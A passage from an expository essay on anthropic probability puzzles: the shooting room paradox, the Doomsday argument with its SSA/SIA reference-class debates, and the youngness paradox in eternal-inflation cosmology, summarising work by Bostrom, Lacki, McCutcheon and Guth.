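Reeves and Ivanhoe (2023), in *The Snake Eyes Paradox*, get the same result for a version in which the groups double in size. They also show that the probabilities of a player's possible places in line can be arbitrarily close to equal. For example, a player could have one chance in a million of being first, with each later place 99.9999% as likely as the one before. The chance of dying is still exactly 1/36. According to *Snake Eyes Cross Examination*, a mathematician hired to settle a prediction market on the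 puzzle asked why the infinite game should behave like the limit of finite ones. The calculation with nearly equal probabilities avoids that question because it applies directly to the infinite game.

Bartha and Hitchcock were uneasy about favouring low numbers, because George has no reason to think his number is low. So they developed a second solution, which uses infinitely small quantities to treat all the numbers alike. In this solution, as in the game with a high limit, learning that George has entered lowers the probability that the game ever ends from 1 to 5/162. George's 1/36 and Tracy's 90% are then both correct.

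McCutcheon (2018), in the unpublished preprint *Unbounded expectations and the Shooting Room*, objects to both solutions because a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from a group whose members all use the same unequal probabilities. For example, if a billion people each think they have a 1% chance of entering in the third round, each should be willing to pay one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if they do. The bookmaker collects $10 million and pays out at most $90.

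McCutcheon objects to the second solution by considering the probability that George is in the last group that survives. George has to survive his own roll and the next group has to die, so the probability should be 35/36 × 1/36, or 2.7%. But Bartha and Hitchcock's figures give 5/162 × 9%, or about 0.28%. For that to be right, the group after George's would have to be less likely to die just because he had entered.

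William Eckhardt's version of the puzzle replaces the shooting with a $100 bet that the dice won't show a double six. According to McCutcheon, Eckhardt thinks that players shouldn't consider themselves typical until the game is over, and that before then they have only about a 3% chance of being among the 90% who lose. McCutcheon objects that a player's confidence in being a loser would then rise from 3% to 90% on hearing that the game is over, which they were already certain would happen. If they know they will be 90% confident tomorrow, and won't have forgotten anything or made a mistake, it is hard to see why they should be only 3% confident today.

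McCutcheon doesn't think there is a fully satisfying solution, and attributes this to the infinite expected number of players. If *p* is the chance of surviving each round, the expected number is 1 + 9*p* + 90*p*² + …, which is finite only if *p* is less than 1/10. Suppose players survive on a double six and die otherwise. The expected number of players is then about 1.35. A player who enters should be 13/18 confident of being the only one ever to play, in which case the player dies. If others play too, a tenth of all players survive, so the chance of surviving is 5/18 × 1/10, or 1/36. Counting everyone who ever enters therefore gives the same chance of survival as the dice. In any real game, the number of rounds would be limited because the executioner would run out of people.

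### The Doomsday argument

Leslie developed the shooting room in connection with the Doomsday argument, which uses our position in the order of human births to predict how many people will ever live. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* explains that one of the argument's central premises is that each person should reason as if they were a randomly chosen human.

Lacki uses an estimate that 109 billion people have been born so far. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in all or 200 trillion, and that ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. If the reference class is all humans who ever live, then under SSA the probability of having a particular birth rank near 109 billion is 1 in 200 billion for the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion for the larger. Learning that one has such a rank therefore raises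 the odds of the smaller total a thousandfold, from 5:95 to 5,000:95, and its probability to 98%.

If the reference class is everyone alive now, the probability of the smaller total stays at 5%. The class contains about eight billion people whichever total is right, so your chance of being any particular one of them is the same on both hypotheses. The same is true if the class is everyone born so far.

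In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom warns against defining the reference class by reference to oneself, as "people alive now" does. His example is a washing machine equally likely to stop at any time within an hour. After 2 minutes and 5 seconds, you check and find it running. If you chose when to check, the chance that it stops within the next ten minutes is 17%. But suppose a computer knew when the machine would stop and picked a random moment before then for your check. An early check is then evidence of an early stop, so the chance rises to 52%.

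In the version with the computer, the chance that the machine stops within the next thirty seconds is about 6%. The computer picked the moment of the check from the whole time the machine runs. It would therefore be wrong to treat the check, which came five seconds after the two-minute mark, as a random moment between that mark and the time the machine stops. Doing so would put the chance at 30%.

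Leslie was willing to use the class of everyone born at the same time as you or later. This class seems to support an early end to humanity, since you would be among its first members if humanity continued. Leslie thought the tiny prior probability of humanity ending in the week of your birth was enough to prevent an absurd conclusion. Bostrom replies that the size of the shift toward early extinction depends on the class one uses, while the evidence about wars and asteroids stays the same, so a low prior could offset at most one of these shifts.

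That is a good objection to choosing a class and then trusting the prior to correct it. But the washing machine has a right class only because the computer picked. Nothing picked our birth ranks, so the example doesn't show that we should count all humans who ever live rather than only those alive now.

Someone who accepts SSA and counts all humans may still be leaving out nonhuman observers who belong in the class. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom supposes that we know of a million small civilizations with 200 billion people each and a million large ones with 200 trillion each. Humanity is one of these, but we don't know which kind. Nearly everyone lives in a large civilization, so the fact that you are human changes the odds that humanity is small from 5:95 to 5:95,000. The fact that you are among the first 200 billion humans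 then multiplies those odds by a thousand, which brings them back to 5:95.

Suppose we know only that 200 trillion aliens exist, whatever happens to us. The class then contains about 200 trillion observers if humanity is small and 400 trillion if it isn't. The probability that humanity is small rises from 5% to about 9.5%, compared with 98% in the original argument.

Bostrom uses the same condition against a version of the Doomsday argument about a single life. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver suggested that, if the Doomsday argument worked, people who had just learned of it should expect to die before they finished reading. One of Bostrom's replies is that the reference class should also include other people's moments of experience. We know roughly how long other people live, and including their moments cancels the shift toward an early death.

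SIA cancels the shift even if there are no aliens. It favours the larger total by a thousand to one because that total contains a thousand times as many people, and the birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor. Lacki objects that nobody begins by assuming that a galactic future is 10²⁰ times as likely as extinction in 2100 and then becomes less confident on learning the date. A defender of SIA could answer that nobody could begin there, since we all know roughly when we live before we think about the question.

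The shooting room suggests another objection, because George shouldn't raise his estimate of the chance of a double six just because most players die in the last round. Hanson (1996), in a message to an online discussion titled *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, calls the game an explicit counterexample to the Doomsday argument, since it shows that we could know things that would make the argument irrelevant. Hanson reports that Leslie accepted this but denied that we know such things about humanity. If the 5% described something like a future roll of fair dice, raising it to 98% would be the same mistake as George expecting to die. Our actual 5% comes from uncertain guesses about nuclear war and new technology, so further evidence could more plausibly change it.

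### The same argument from outside

Lacki shows that the Doomsday argument doesn't depend on any special feature of the beginning or end of history. One popular form of the argument treats the fraction of all humans already born as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 95% confidence, the fraction is between 2.5% and 97.5%, so between about 3 billion and 4.3 trillion people are still to be born. In Lacki's parody, the Noonday argument, we are unlikely to be near the middle of history. This rules out, also with 95% confidence, a future population of roughly 100 to 120 billion, but allows for trillions more people or none.

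The version based on SSA is harder to reverse. It counts against a large total because you are less likely to have any particular birth rank, early or late, when there are more ranks. If the prior probability of a total *N* is proportional to 1/*N*, the probability given your rank is proportional to 1/*N*². With 109 billion people born so far, the chance that the total will reach 200 trillion is then about 0.05%.

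The same penalty applies to any hypothesis that adds observers to the class, not only to those about the future. At its extreme, the penalty favours the view that you are the only conscious being in the world. Lacki finds this unacceptable and concludes that which observer you are should not directly count for or against a theory of the world.

Lacki argues that the Doomsday argument fails when people apply it to themselves but can work for an outside observer. Suppose a visitor who can see all of human history picks one person at random and tells a colleague only that the person's birth rank is 109 billion. The colleague should raise the probability of the smaller total from 5% to 98%, because the pick is an event in the world and its result is more likely under the smaller total. If there were 200 trillion people, the visitor would almost certainly have picked someone with a much higher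 rank.

The person with that rank can't reason in the same way about themselves. On both hypotheses, there is a 109 billionth human with that person's evidence, and no event selected this person from all the others. The colleague's reference class is settled, because it is everyone the visitor might have picked. Someone who accepts SSA would still insist that we should reason as if there had been such a pick. Lacki's distinction explains why the argument looks so much like sound statistics.

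### Young universes in eternal inflation

The date count gave sensible answers for Windows 95 and did not change ordinary estimates of human extinction, but cosmologists have found a case in which it gives absurd answers.

Inflation is a period of extremely fast expansion in the early universe. Guth explains in *Eternal inflation and its implications* why, in most models, some region is always still inflating. Inflation is driven by a high-energy state called the false vacuum. Where the false vacuum decays, it leaves a "pocket universe" like the one we see. But it expands faster than it decays, so its volume keeps growing and it produces pocket universes forever.

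The number of pockets is infinite, and the fraction of them with any given property is infinity divided by infinity. Guth compares this to asking what fraction of the whole numbers are odd. In the usual order, the fraction approaches 1/2 as one counts further. If the numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but the fraction approaches 2/3.

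To get an answer, physicists have to cut off the count somewhere. An obvious way is to do a date count, by extending a clock from the false vacuum into all the pockets, choosing a late date, and counting what exists then. According to Guth, the number of pockets grows by a factor of about exp(10³⁷) every second, so at any date almost all of them have only just formed, which he calls the youngness paradox.

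We can see that our universe isn't a fraction of a second old, so we can exclude universes that young, as an instance of Windows 95 can exclude the early period. Guth gives an example in which this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a civilization as advanced as ours needs some minimum time to develop. If another civilization in our universe is one second ahead of us, our universe must be at least one second older than that minimum. Universes old enough for us outnumber those old enough for the other civilization by exp(10³⁷) to one. We should therefore be practically certain that nobody in the visible universe is even a second ahead of us.

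Guth suggests this might explain why searches for alien signals have found nothing, but he finds it more plausible that the counting method is wrong.

Guth's earlier paper *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* gives a simpler model. At step *n*, 2ⁿ pockets form. Each lasts a long time, and conscious beings are spread evenly over its lifetime. Suppose a pocket lasts 1,000 steps. At any late date, half of the existing pockets formed at the latest step, and 99.9% formed within the last ten. In a date count, nearly everyone is therefore in the first 1% of their pocket's lifetime. But of everyone who ever lives in the pockets formed by that date, only 1% live in that first part.

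The rule that a history share is a weighted average of the date shares holds only when the total number of beings is finite. When growth never stops, the total is infinite, and the share in young pockets depends on whether one groups the beings by date or by pocket. Even if 99.9% of the beings at every late date are in young pockets, this doesn't imply that about 99.9% of all beings are. The total could be finite only if pockets stopped forming, and the last ones would then grow old, so that at later dates most beings would be in old pockets. The shooting room without a limit also gives two answers, 1/36 if the players are grouped by round and 90% if they are grouped by game.

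Observations are also evidence against the date count. The radiation left over from the hot early universe cools as the universe ages, and is now about 2.73 degrees above absolute zero. According to *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011), Max Tegmark calculated that if we count with an ordinary clock, a method known as the proper-time cutoff, the probability of our measuring a temperature below 3 degrees is one in 10 to the power 10⁵⁶. The paper concludes that we can rule out this method.

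*Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse* (2011) also finds the proper-time cutoff inconsistent with the world we observe. It considers the reply that observers like us might be rarer per unit volume in hotter, younger universes. That is possible, but it is unclear how it could make up for such an enormous difference in volume. *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010) likewise treats the method as already ruled out, and derives another absurd result from it, that time would be overwhelmingly likely to end within the next second.

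One alternative is to keep a cutoff but apply it in scale-factor time, which measures how much space has expanded instead of how many seconds have passed. The fastest-inflating regions then don't grow so much more than others between one tick of the clock and the next. The preference for young universes remains, but it acts over billions of years instead of tiny fractions of a second, and the 2011 paper on cutoffs describes its effects as undetectable. However, this clock breaks down in places that aren't expanding, such as the clumps of dark matter around galaxies.

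The choice of clock matters because pocket universes don't share a date. No signal can travel between the places where two pockets form, and observers moving differently can disagree about which formed first. Copies of Windows 95 share a calendar, so "running now" picks out a definite group, but which pocket universes are "existing now" depends on how a physicist chooses to extend a clock from one to another. *The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2007) argues that the youngness paradox comes from this choice and isn't a real feature of the universe.

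An important exception would arise if some physical field acted as a clock that observers in every pocket could read. The order in which pockets formed would then be a fact, and *The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* concludes that the paradox would have to be taken seriously. The theory would predict the preference for young universes, and our own universe would be strong evidence against the theory.

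The choice of cutoff matters less for properties that don't change as a universe ages. *Self-Organised Localisation* (2021) studies a field whose value is effectively the same in a newly formed universe as in one 13.7 billion years old. Counting too many young universes shouldn't affect predictions about that field, although the paper leaves open whether the paradox could return through the separate field that drives inflation.
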